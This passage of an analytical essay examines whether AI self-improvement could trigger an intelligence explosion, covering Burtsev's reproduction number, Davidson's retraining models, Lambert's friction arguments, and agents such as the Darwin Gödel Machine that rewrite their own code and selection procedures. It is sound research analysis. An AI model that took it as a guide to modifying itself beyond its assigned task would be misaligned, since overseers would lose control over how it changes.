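The evidence is mixed on whether AI is above the threshold. Forethought uses a parameter *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and an explosion requires *r* to be above 1. It cites Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, to reach the threshold, a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents.

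These results are compatible, because Forethought asks what would happen after AI took over all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of the help AI gives now. Both figures are uncertain. The 9% is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and the return appears to be rising. Epoch AI's estimate measures effort by the number of researchers, so it may overstate how much of the progress came from people rather than from more computing power for experiments.

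### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, the average number of people that each case infects, to tell whether an outbreak will grow. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

*R* = χ*a*/σ

The three quantities are:

- *a*, the recursive gain, which is how much a small increase in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way;
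- χ, the operational closure, which is the fraction of that gain (between 0 and 1) that survives evaluation, integration and training to reach a successor system; and
- σ, the hardness of the frontier, which is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult as capability rises.

If *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then *R* is 0.75, and the effect of any extra improvement shrinks with each pass through the loop. If the laboratory wastes less and χ rises to 0.8, *R* becomes 1.2 and the effect grows.

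The threshold is at 1 because that is where two opposing effects on the speed of research balance. Without delays, and with capability on a logarithmic scale, each small step forward raises the speed of research in proportion to χ*a*, because AI gets better, and lowers it in proportion to σ, because the remaining problems are harder. Research therefore speeds up when χ*a* is greater than σ, which is when *R* is greater than 1. If capability is the logarithm of *A*, the exponent in the earlier equation is *E* = 1 + χ*a* − σ, so *E* is greater than 1 exactly when *R* is. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently arrived at a closely related threshold.

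*R* does not depend on AI reaching a particular level of intelligence. In the simplest version of the model, it does not depend on the speed of research either. A company that doubles its staff and chips can make progress much faster while *R* stays the same. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that AI has become self-amplifying, and an *R* slightly above 1 can be hard to notice at first.

*R* can also rise above 1 and then fall back. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, it starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 as the laboratory gets better at using AI's work, and drops below 1 well before artificial general intelligence (AGI) because further improvements have become too hard to find. In another, *R* stays below 1 throughout, but the loop still brings AGI forward from 24 years away to about 21. Burtsev chose these parameters for illustration, and nobody has yet measured *a*, χ or σ directly,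 so the dates are not forecasts.

The model also includes a generation interval, τ, which is the delay between an improvement in AI and the time when that improvement makes later research more productive. The interval doesn't affect whether *R* is above 1, but it limits how fast the amplification can go. When research is very fast compared with the delay, the effect of an extra improvement grows at a rate of ln(*R*)/τ, multiplying by *R* once every τ. More staff and chips can bring a laboratory closer to that limit, but only a larger *R* or a shorter τ can raise it.

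Burtsev's model thus has a generation interval but no distinct generations. Improvements arrive continuously, and each one feeds back into research after its own delay. Human populations are similar. Parents may be about thirty years older than their children on average, but babies are born every day, so no date marks the start of a new generation.

### What a count of generations leaves out

Suppose that each generation of AI is 1.5 times as capable as the one before, on some scale where multiplication makes sense. If a generation takes six months, capability grows by a factor of 2.25 in a year. If a generation takes one month and the gain is still 1.5 times, capability grows by a factor of about 130. But shorter generations could easily bring smaller gains. If each monthly generation is about 1.07 times as capable as the one before, capability again grows by a factor of about 2.25 in a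 year.

| Gain per generation | Generation interval | Generations in a year | Gain in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6 months | 2 | 2.25 times |
| 1.5 times | 1 month | 12 | about 130 times |
| 1.07 times | 1 month | 12 | about 2.25 times |

A gain of *G* per generation and an interval of *T* years between generations give a yearly gain of *G*^(1/*T*). Two forecasters who both expect twelve generations next year can disagree by a factor of nearly 60 about how capable AI will be at the end of it if they expect different gains per generation, so the number of generations alone doesn't predict capability.

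Burtsev's limit follows the same arithmetic. With *R* = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an extra improvement grows by a factor of 2.25 each year. This effect is the lead over where capability would otherwise have been, so *R* can't simply be read as the gain in total capability per generation.

Whether a shorter interval speeds up progress depends on why it got shorter. If researchers produce improvements at a steady rate and the company just ships them more often, each release contains less, as in the last row of the table. If researchers need better AI before they can do the next piece of work, getting it sooner speeds them up. The gain per generation could then hold steady for a while, though a 1.5-fold gain from a month's work would require very productive agents. The months it takes to train a new system also limit how short the interval can get. Forethought counts this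 as one of two major obstacles to an explosion driven by software alone, and Tom Davidson has modelled it in more detail.

### Models with several parents

Chalmers's step from "better than people at designing machines" to "able to design something better than itself" works only if people designed the machine on their own. That was a natural assumption in 1965 and in 2010, but people now design frontier models with a great deal of help from earlier models. A new model could be better than any human at AI research and still be worse than the team of people and models that built it, in which case it couldn't design a better model on its own.

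The argument can be repaired if the new model joins the team instead of replacing it. If the new model makes the team better, the next model should be better too, or at least arrive sooner. But then the thing that improves from one step to the next is the whole research operation, which includes people, chips and evaluation procedures as well as AI. Burtsev's model describes this whole operation.

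An AI model can help develop another by writing its training code, running experiments, finding bugs, or generating or selecting training data, which Genewein and colleagues think is plausibly already happening. Several models do this work at the same time, and older models can keep contributing alongside a new one. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), its launch post for that model family, OpenAI reports that its researchers were already using GPT-5.6 heavily during internal testing. Average daily output tokens per active researcher were more than twice the highest level reached with GPT-5.5.

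This makes it hard to number generations by descent. Suppose that people did half the work on a new model, a second-generation model did 30% and a third-generation model did 20%. If a model is always one generation later than its latest contributor, the new one belongs to the fourth generation. Under this rule, a model can gain a whole generation because a newer model fixed a few bugs. If a model is instead one generation later than the average of its contributors, weighted by their share of the work and with people counted as generation zero, the new one belongs to generation 2.2. The weighted average better reflects who did the work, but it requires knowing each contributor's share, which no company has published.

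A much clearer case of descent seemed to appear in July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a claim from OpenAI's launch presentation about Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and Luna, the smallest. A researcher gave Sol a short prompt, described as "fairly under-specified", telling it to find the right training settings, choose chips, start the run and check that everything was working. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

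The Decoder later added a correction from Jason Liu, who also works at OpenAI. According to Liu, most of the configuration already existed because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. Sol adapted it to a smaller model and ran the job, which Liu estimated would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. That is substantial engineering work, but much less than designing a successor, and by Liu's account Sol had no part in Luna's pretraining.

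OpenAI was more cautious in writing than in the presentation. The launch post does not say that Sol trained Luna, and it mentions "improving another model" only as one of the tasks in an internal set of tests. The self-improvement section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) doesn't mention the episode either. OpenAI concluded that none of the three models reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement. On a shorter version of PostTrainBench, with five hours and one chip per task, Sol closed about 50% of the gap between the base model and its official instruction-tuned version, compared with about 39% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, often relied on a narrow set of strategies and could not yet reliably design and carry out full post-training recipes across different models and goals.

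Luna is weaker than Sol, so even on the most generous reading it isn't the next step in Good's series. On OpenAI's combined index of AI research tasks, Sol scores 57.9 and Luna scores 41.9, almost the same as GPT-5.5 at 41.7. A chain in which each model trains a smaller and less capable one would not lead to an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's launch post says that "the number identifies the generation", so Sol and Luna belong to the same generation, even though Sol partly trained Luna.

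Sol has also improved the system it runs on. OpenAI's *How GPT-5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how Sol rewrote the low-level programs that run the model on its chips. This and related work by Sol cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, a small model that guesses the next few tokens for the main one to check, and the resulting changes increased the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. If OpenAI uses part of the savings for internal research, it can run more agents on the same chips, and AI will have helped speed up AI research without a new generation of the main model. However, lower running costs don't make a model more intelligent, and there is a limit to how much waste can be removed.

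The threshold still applies when there are several contributors. Burtsev extends the reproduction number to a network of laboratories, and the same arithmetic could apply to several lines of models inside one company. Suppose that an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to a further improvement 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and another 0.4 times as large at the other. Each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone. Together they turn each unit of improvement into 1.1 units, then 1.21, and so on, so the network as a whole can sustain one. In general, *R* is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that lists how much each laboratory's improvements contribute to further improvements at every laboratory, including itself.

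This could matter a lot in practice, since ideas and staff move between companies. In Burtsev's scenario of an open ecosystem, three laboratories that are each below the threshold still go from AGI to superintelligence in about 2.8 years. In the scenario with closed laboratories, the same transition takes 6.1 years, even though the leading laboratory starts exactly at the threshold. Again, these parameters are illustrative.

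### Losses in the loop

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models now play a central part in their own development but doubts that this will lead to an explosion. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that an explosion needs a closed loop, bigger gains in each round than the last, and no loss of efficiency along the way. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three, so that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential.

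Some of this friction comes from the research itself. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on a test set, but the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting there without making the model worse at other things. Adding agents also brings diminishing returns, because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas and few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day to give them. People also still decide which projects get chips, and a company is unlikely to let an AI system decide how to use billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

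The best reply is that a loop can lose a great deal and still amplify. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases about 2.4 neutrons on average. A reactor keeps going as long as one of them splits another nucleus, so it can lose more than half its neutrons. In Burtsev's terms, Lambert's losses reduce χ, but the loop still amplifies if χ*a* is greater than σ. If *a*/σ is 1.5 and 20% of each gain is lost, *R* is 1.2, and the effect of an improvement is about six times as large after ten rounds. If 40% is lost, *R* is 0.9, and only about a third of the effect is left after ten rounds. To rule out an explosion, one therefore has to show that the losses are large enough to stop the loop from amplifying.

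Lambert goes further and argues that losses grow as a company adds more agents. Burtsev's model allows for this too, since human review or a shortage of chips for experiments could make χ fall as the volume of AI work rises, and the loop would then limit itself. Cunningham and colleagues include the same possibility among their bottlenecks. If AI lacks the "taste" for some parts of research, extra computing power for agents becomes less and less useful without more people.

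Lambert also thinks it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem. OpenAI's published tests involve much smaller groups. They compared one GPT-5.6 agent with four working in parallel on three benchmarks, and with sixteen on two of them. The larger groups got better results in less time. Benchmark tasks are a favourable case, however, because their answers are quick to check. A new training method may need weeks of expensive experiments before anyone knows whether it works.

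Some losses have become smaller inside OpenAI. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them, because coding agents had become good at this troubleshooting. But OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

Human research has also always involved duplicated work, office politics and narrow measures of success, so historical estimates of *r*, like the ones Forethought uses, already include their effects. This reply is weaker against Lambert's point about similar ideas, because a thousand human researchers differ from one another far more than a thousand copies of one model do.

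For now, the estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15% supports Lambert's view that the loop does not sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues find that the return to better models has been rising recently, while laboratories were adding agents very quickly, which is less favourable to that view. If losses grow with the number of agents as Lambert expects, the return should level off or fall before reaching the threshold.

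## Whether training time keeps generations apart

Training time is the strongest reason to expect model generations to persist even if AI does most of the research. The argument is that the largest gains need a new base model, which takes months to train, and that ideas agents find during those months have to wait for the next run. If so, progress will keep coming in steps that are months apart, however quickly agents produce ideas.

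Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run, now due to start in January, which gives the company more time for security and alignment work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic has pointed out that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks late would be about 14% more efficient.

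### Gains that need a new base model

Some of the largest gains of 2024 and 2025 did not need a larger pretraining run. o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, and Lorica attributes much of its lead to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute because OpenAI concentrated on post-training. The new post-training methods were probably not yet mature enough to use on a model as large as GPT-4.5.

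Anthropic seems to think that companies could still make this substitution. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post on pretraining loss, lists three objections to using loss as a common limit. One is that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This concern would be odd if only new base models could bring large gains.

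Base models have become more important again in 2026. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February than it did from 2022 until then. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic thinks progress could keep speeding up as AI takes on more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A better pretraining method only helps models pretrained with it, so these gains have to wait for a new pretraining run, unlike improvements to post-training and scaffolds.

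### How long a run takes

In March 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought put the length of a frontier training run at about three months in the research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Release dates are a poor guide to how long runs take now because, as Epoch AI notes, weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement. Updating the three-month figure therefore requires indirect evidence.

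Epoch AI found that frontier training runs had become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Extending that trend from three months in March 2025 gives one estimate of a little over five months by December 2026.

According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the limit of 10²⁶ operations that McCandlish gave for most Claude models of 2026 suggests a shorter training time, especially as it includes post-training. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that limit in about a month, though a company could also use fewer chips for longer. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" allows exceptions, and that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have used more. Three months is still a reasonable guess for the largest models, but many frontier models could now train in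 a month or less.

Companies could use efficiency gains to shorten training runs much further. In September 2026, the AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. On the same chips, a saving of that size would cut a 90-day run to less than two days. Magic instead used ten times more compute to train a model that beat every public open base model in its tests. Companies normally also choose a better model over a shorter run. Magic compared its results only with open-weight models, so the leading laboratories may already have much of this efficiency.

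Training runs also have a maximum worthwhile length. In *The Longest Training Run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued that runs of more than 14 to 15 months would achieve less than runs that started later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI has since lowered the estimate to about nine months. Such a limit follows if a run keeps the chips and methods it starts with while the best available efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g*. For a fixed finishing date, a run that starts at time *s* and lasts *L* does useful training in proportion to e^(*gs*) · *L*. Starting later raises the first factor but lowers the second, and the product is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, and 1/*g* is about 8.6 months.

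The longest sensible training run gets shorter as research speeds up. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the limit would be about one month. A company that trained for three months would finish with a model that a later, shorter run could beat.

### One more doubling

Davidson's theoretical argument depends on training runs getting shorter. Davidson measures acceleration by *N*, the number of times software has to double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles. A lower *N* means faster acceleration. Davidson's rough estimate, which ignores retraining, is that *N* is five once AI does all the research, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

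With retraining, each cycle of progress has two parts: researchers improve the software, and then the company trains a new model with it. To double the overall pace, both parts have to take half as long. Five doublings of software are enough to halve the research time. The company can use one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and only five of the six make AI more capable.

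Davidson says this makes acceleration take about 20% longer. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, each later one takes 2^(−1/*N*) times as long as the one before. The total time for all of them is a geometric series:

*T* + *T* · 2^(−1/*N*) + *T* · 2^(−2/*N*) + … = *T*/(1 − 2^(−1/*N*))

For *N* = 5 this comes to 7.7*T*, and for *N* = 6 it comes to 9.2*T*, which is 19% more.

| *N* without retraining | Total time | *N* with retraining | Total time | Increase |
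|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*T* | 2 | 3.4*T* | 71% |
| 5 | 7.7*T* | 6 | 9.2*T* | 19% |
| 20 | 29.4*T* | 21 | 30.8*T* | 5% |

Retraining therefore matters most in the fastest scenarios. It adds one doubling whatever *N* is, and one is a lot when *N* is small.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) added this rule to a larger simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The simulation starts when AI can fully automate AI research and holds the supply of chips fixed. They put the chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress in a single year at 57% with retraining and 56% without. For ten years' worth in one year, the figures are 19% and 17%.

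Retraining doesn't lower these chances, partly because *N* is usually large in the simulation. It equals 1/(*p*(1 − 1/*r*)), where *r* is the return to research effort and *p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel research labour doubles. With the paper's median values of 0.3 for *p* and 1.2 for *r*, *N* is 20, not 5, so one more doubling makes little difference. The rule also works in reverse. When progress slows, companies can let their runs get longer again, which softens the slowdown. This may explain why the figures with retraining are slightly higher, though differences of one or two points could also be due to chance.

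If Davidson's theory is right, training time won't keep generations apart for long. Each time the pace of progress doubled, the length of a training run would halve, so software would improve by the same amount during every run. Generations would stay equally large by this measure, but they would come 90 days apart, then 45, then 22, until the intervals were too short for anyone to plan around.

### When automation comes suddenly

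Davidson also built two simple spreadsheet models, which show much longer delays. Both start when an AI system capable of automating the research has just finished a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ operations and software progress is about ten times faster than in early 2025. In the model with retraining, half of the chips from that run then do research and the other half continue to train the AI. In the model without retraining, all of them do research and every new algorithm takes effect immediately. The table gives the number of months until capability goes to infinity. Rows with a lower *N* also have a shorter initial software doubling time, which falls from 1.4 months in the first row to half a month in the last.

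| *N* | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

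The delay is mostly at the start, when new training adds little to the AI's original 100 days. By day 60, better algorithms have made each new operation worth four of the original ones, but the AI's total effective training is only 1.6 times what it was on the first day. By day 100, the total is 2.5 times its starting level. It then grows much faster because new training soon outweighs the original run. Davidson warns that the note is rough, and its table implies a 13-fold increase by day 200, while its text gives 100-fold.

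The theory and the spreadsheets give different results because they use different lengths for training runs. In the theory, runs get shorter as research speeds up, so by the time progress is ten times faster, a 100-day run has shrunk to ten days. The spreadsheets pair tenfold faster progress with a run of 100 or 30 days. The theory is a better guide if AI takes over research gradually, and the spreadsheets are better if it happens suddenly.

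Anthropic's figures look gradual so far, although a rise from nothing to 26% of model research and development in six months is fast. Nobody has shown that training runs are getting shorter at the same rate, and runs were getting longer up to 2025. The real delay is therefore probably between the two predictions. If most frontier runs now last about a month, the 30-day column is more relevant.

The main spreadsheet includes retraining but has no generations. It models a single endless training run, in which every better algorithm immediately applies to all further training. Davidson says that Ege Erdil, a sceptic about long software explosions, made a version in which the company has to train each new model from scratch. Davidson gives no results from that version.

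Erdil's version should be slower. A new model started on day 60 with half of the original chips would take 50 days just to match the old one, even with algorithms four times as efficient. Further training would improve the old model from the first day. A company would start again only if the new method couldn't use the old weights, for example because it needed a different kind of network. How distinct future generations are may therefore depend on how often AI researchers invent such methods.

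### Overlapping runs and a floor on training time

Davidson's theory assumes that research and training take turns, which Davidson acknowledges is a simplification. Researchers keep finding improvements while a model trains, and a company can start another run before the first one ends. Training also uses less of the hardware than the spreadsheet assumes. Denain and Wu write in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that companies use most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final runs.

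Overlapping training runs brings generations closer together but shortens the delay between an idea and its use much less. Suppose that every run takes 90 days and the next begins when the last one ends. An idea waits an average of 45 days for a run to start and another 90 for it to finish, for a total of 135 days. If the company instead starts a run every 18 days, with five in progress at a time, the average wait for a start falls to nine days and the total to 99. New base models arrive five times as often, but the delay falls by only about a quarter. With a fixed number of chips, each run also gets a fifth of the hardware, which is a serious drawback for the largest models.

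Shorter runs would reduce the delay, but runs probably can't keep getting shorter. Each training step needs the weights from the previous one. Engineers can divide the work within a step among more chips, but those chips have to exchange results before the next step begins. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists the need to do some work in sequence among the limits of measuring progress by effective compute. A new algorithm that needs fewer steps shortens training more or less automatically. If it only makes each step cheaper in compute, communication between chips may limit the time saved. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training can't be divided up enough.

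A minimum training time would change the shape of progress. In the earlier example with an exponent *E* of 1.5, efficiency starts at 1, initially grows at 100% a year and goes to infinity after two years. If a better model instead arrives only every three months, and the speed of research depends entirely on the latest one, efficiency rises by a factor of 1.25 in the first three months and 1.8 in the eighth three-month period. It reaches about 18 after two years.

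If training time has a minimum, progress still accelerates but never becomes infinite in finite time. The interval between models stays the same and the gain from each one grows, so automation would make generations more distinct.

### Algorithms that need large runs

Using efficiency gains to shorten training works only if the better algorithms still work in smaller runs, and some don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example that mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates the effect of scale with a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, where an algorithm that helps equally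 at every scale moves the line up, while one that helps more in larger runs can make it steeper.

Much past algorithmic progress may be of the second kind. An earlier estimate put the total gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the main innovations and found that most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two each, with little sign that they helped more at larger scales.

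The major exception was the Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which replaced an older type called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text together account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. That result is a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer they trained in these experiments had only 29 million weights.

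Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean for self-improvement. Let capability be

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is now the training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect. Davidson's extra doubling then fails completely. Halving *T* to finish sooner cuts capability to 2,500, and no improvement in *A* can make up the difference. Real algorithms are unlikely to be this rigid.

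The same paper also suggests a way around this problem. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their runs were growing. If chips were scarce, AI researchers could look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

Davidson has taken different views of how serious the problem is. Davidson wrote in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve *r* and could "very plausibly block" an explosion driven by software. Halving the median estimate of 1.2 gives an *r* of 0.6, which is below the threshold of 1.

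By late November, Davidson thought the effect was probably small. AI companies are likely to measure algorithmic progress every few months, and their training runs hardly grow in that time, so growth in scale shouldn't inflate their figures much. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that estimates of *r* are too high, but it depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data. It also doesn't show that the next algorithms will work once training runs have become much smaller.

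### Waiting for data and chips

A lack of data, as well as training time, may delay new models. Current models have learned a lot about Transformers from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs people have written about them. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so AI may at first be worse at developing the replacement than it was at developing Transformers. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". Models could write the missing material themselves, but that would take compute and time. Once AI surpasses human experts, companies will also no longer be able to improve their training data by copying what experts do.

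Davidson would be surprised if these problems made an explosion take more than twice as long. On this view, they also shouldn't stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. If steps that would have taken 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, and each step is still half as long as the one before it.

That conclusion depends on the delay being proportional. If each step instead needs four months to collect data, however fast the research goes, the same steps take 16, 10, 7 and 5.5 months. Later steps approach four months but never fall below it. Data collection would then keep generations apart even if training took no time.

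Two people interviewed in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describe delays that look more like the fixed kind. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera to teach AI their job. He thinks that AI would need months of recordings, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning. He says this work depends on a small number of experts and that rushing it would only "produce slop".

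This seems persuasive for most jobs. Davidson calculates that a thousand people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience, and more people could do it faster, but adding people wouldn't remove the trial and error Reed describes. AI research is an easier case, because much of the work happens on the company's own computers and AI can study its own failures there. A software explosion needs progress in AI research first, so slow data collection in other fields would delay AI's spread through the economy more than it would delay the next base model.

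Chips can also cause steps. Worldwide supply grows fairly smoothly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But an individual company gets much of its new capacity in batches, when a data centre opens or a new type of chip arrives. The company may hold back a larger model until then, because older machines would run it too slowly or at too high a cost.

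Epoch AI doubts that sudden improvements in hardware would change its nine-month limit on training runs by much, and thinks engineers could add new chips to a run already under way. A company would still have good reason to begin its largest run when a new site opens. AI agents can't do much in a few months to speed up construction or chip manufacturing, so new sites would open at roughly the same pace as now. In an intelligence explosion that lasted a year, a company might open one or two large sites, and most of its improvements between openings would come from software.

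## Models that improve without a new base model

A company waiting for its next pretraining run can still improve its existing models. It can post-train the same base again, rewrite the scaffold, run the model more cheaply, or let the weights keep changing after release (continual learning). Each of these improvements usually takes less time than pretraining, and some are so small and frequent that nobody would number them.

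| Route | What changes | Time for one step | Natural boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated post-training | The weights, starting from the same base | Hours for a small model, weeks to months for a frontier one | The start and end of each run |
| Better scaffold | Instructions, tools and memory | Minutes to hours | Each saved edit |
| Cheaper or faster running | The number and speed of copies | Days to weeks for software, often years for chips | None in the model itself |
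| Continual learning | The weights, after release | Seconds to a day | None, unless someone saves a copy |

### Post-training the same base again

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet probably share a base model, yet scores rose 10.5 points from the first to the last in eight months on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. These models are easy to count because Anthropic released each as a separate product. Counting gets harder if engineers continue training from the latest checkpoint instead of returning to the base, because training is then continuous and a "new run" may only mean that someone changed the mix of tasks.

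Agents can already do this work on small models. The newsletter Turing Post describes *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere in which agents completed 5,111 training runs over 1,338 attempts to improve other models. The average benchmark score rose from 10.4% to 23.0%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it rose from 22.0% to 41.4%, and to 62.8% when the agents had memory, reusable skills and feedback.

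The agents tried a different training strategy in only about 2% of cases, however poor their results. Advice from people changed the agents' initial plans, but the agents then went back to small adjustments. Giving them two to eight times more computing power made almost no difference on the hardest tasks. Agents like these steadily produce small gains but are much worse at the changes of method that people tend to call a new generation.

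### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks.

The experiment started with one simple coding agent. It ran on the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called 3.6, and had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the software picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new agent first attempted ten tasks, to check that it could still edit code. If it passed, it attempted 50 more, and the most promising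 agents attempted another 140. Every agent that could still edit code went into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The weights did not change in either run, and the gains came from features such as replacing one piece of text instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks with two agents in progress at a time, or roughly eight hours for each new agent, including its tests.

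Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. Its early gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. A version that kept only the latest agent did worse too, because one bad edit made the next improvement harder.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has clear generations by descent, since every agent has a single parent and differs from it by one round of editing. But these generations are a poor measure of progress, because some children were worse than their parents, and performance dipped twice along the line that led to the best agent.

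The new scaffold also raised other models' scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the new one, while OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23.0% to 33.0%. If Claude 3.6 and 3.7 share a base model, the rise from 20% to 59.5% happened without a new one. That rise can't be divided neatly between scaffold and post-training, because the newer model was no better than its predecessor with the old scaffold.

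The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter the procedure that chose parents and kept the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. An agent like that can go through several versions within a single task.

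Better scaffolds can improve a fixed model's results only up to a point. Ao Qu, an MIT researcher who used to work at ByteDance, gives an example in 凤凰网's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026). Qu's team built CORAL, a system in which several agents do research together. Better memory and scaffolds improved it a great deal at first, but on longer tasks it gradually got stuck. Qu argues that a scaffold can tell a model to make a plan, but the quality of the plan still depends on the model. Training the model on its own experience partly overcame this limit, and improving the model and scaffold together worked better than improving either alone. Qu is building a product that does this kind of training and so has an interest in this conclusion, but Zhang and colleagues also think the underlying model limits what their system can achieve.

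### Cheaper running and more copies

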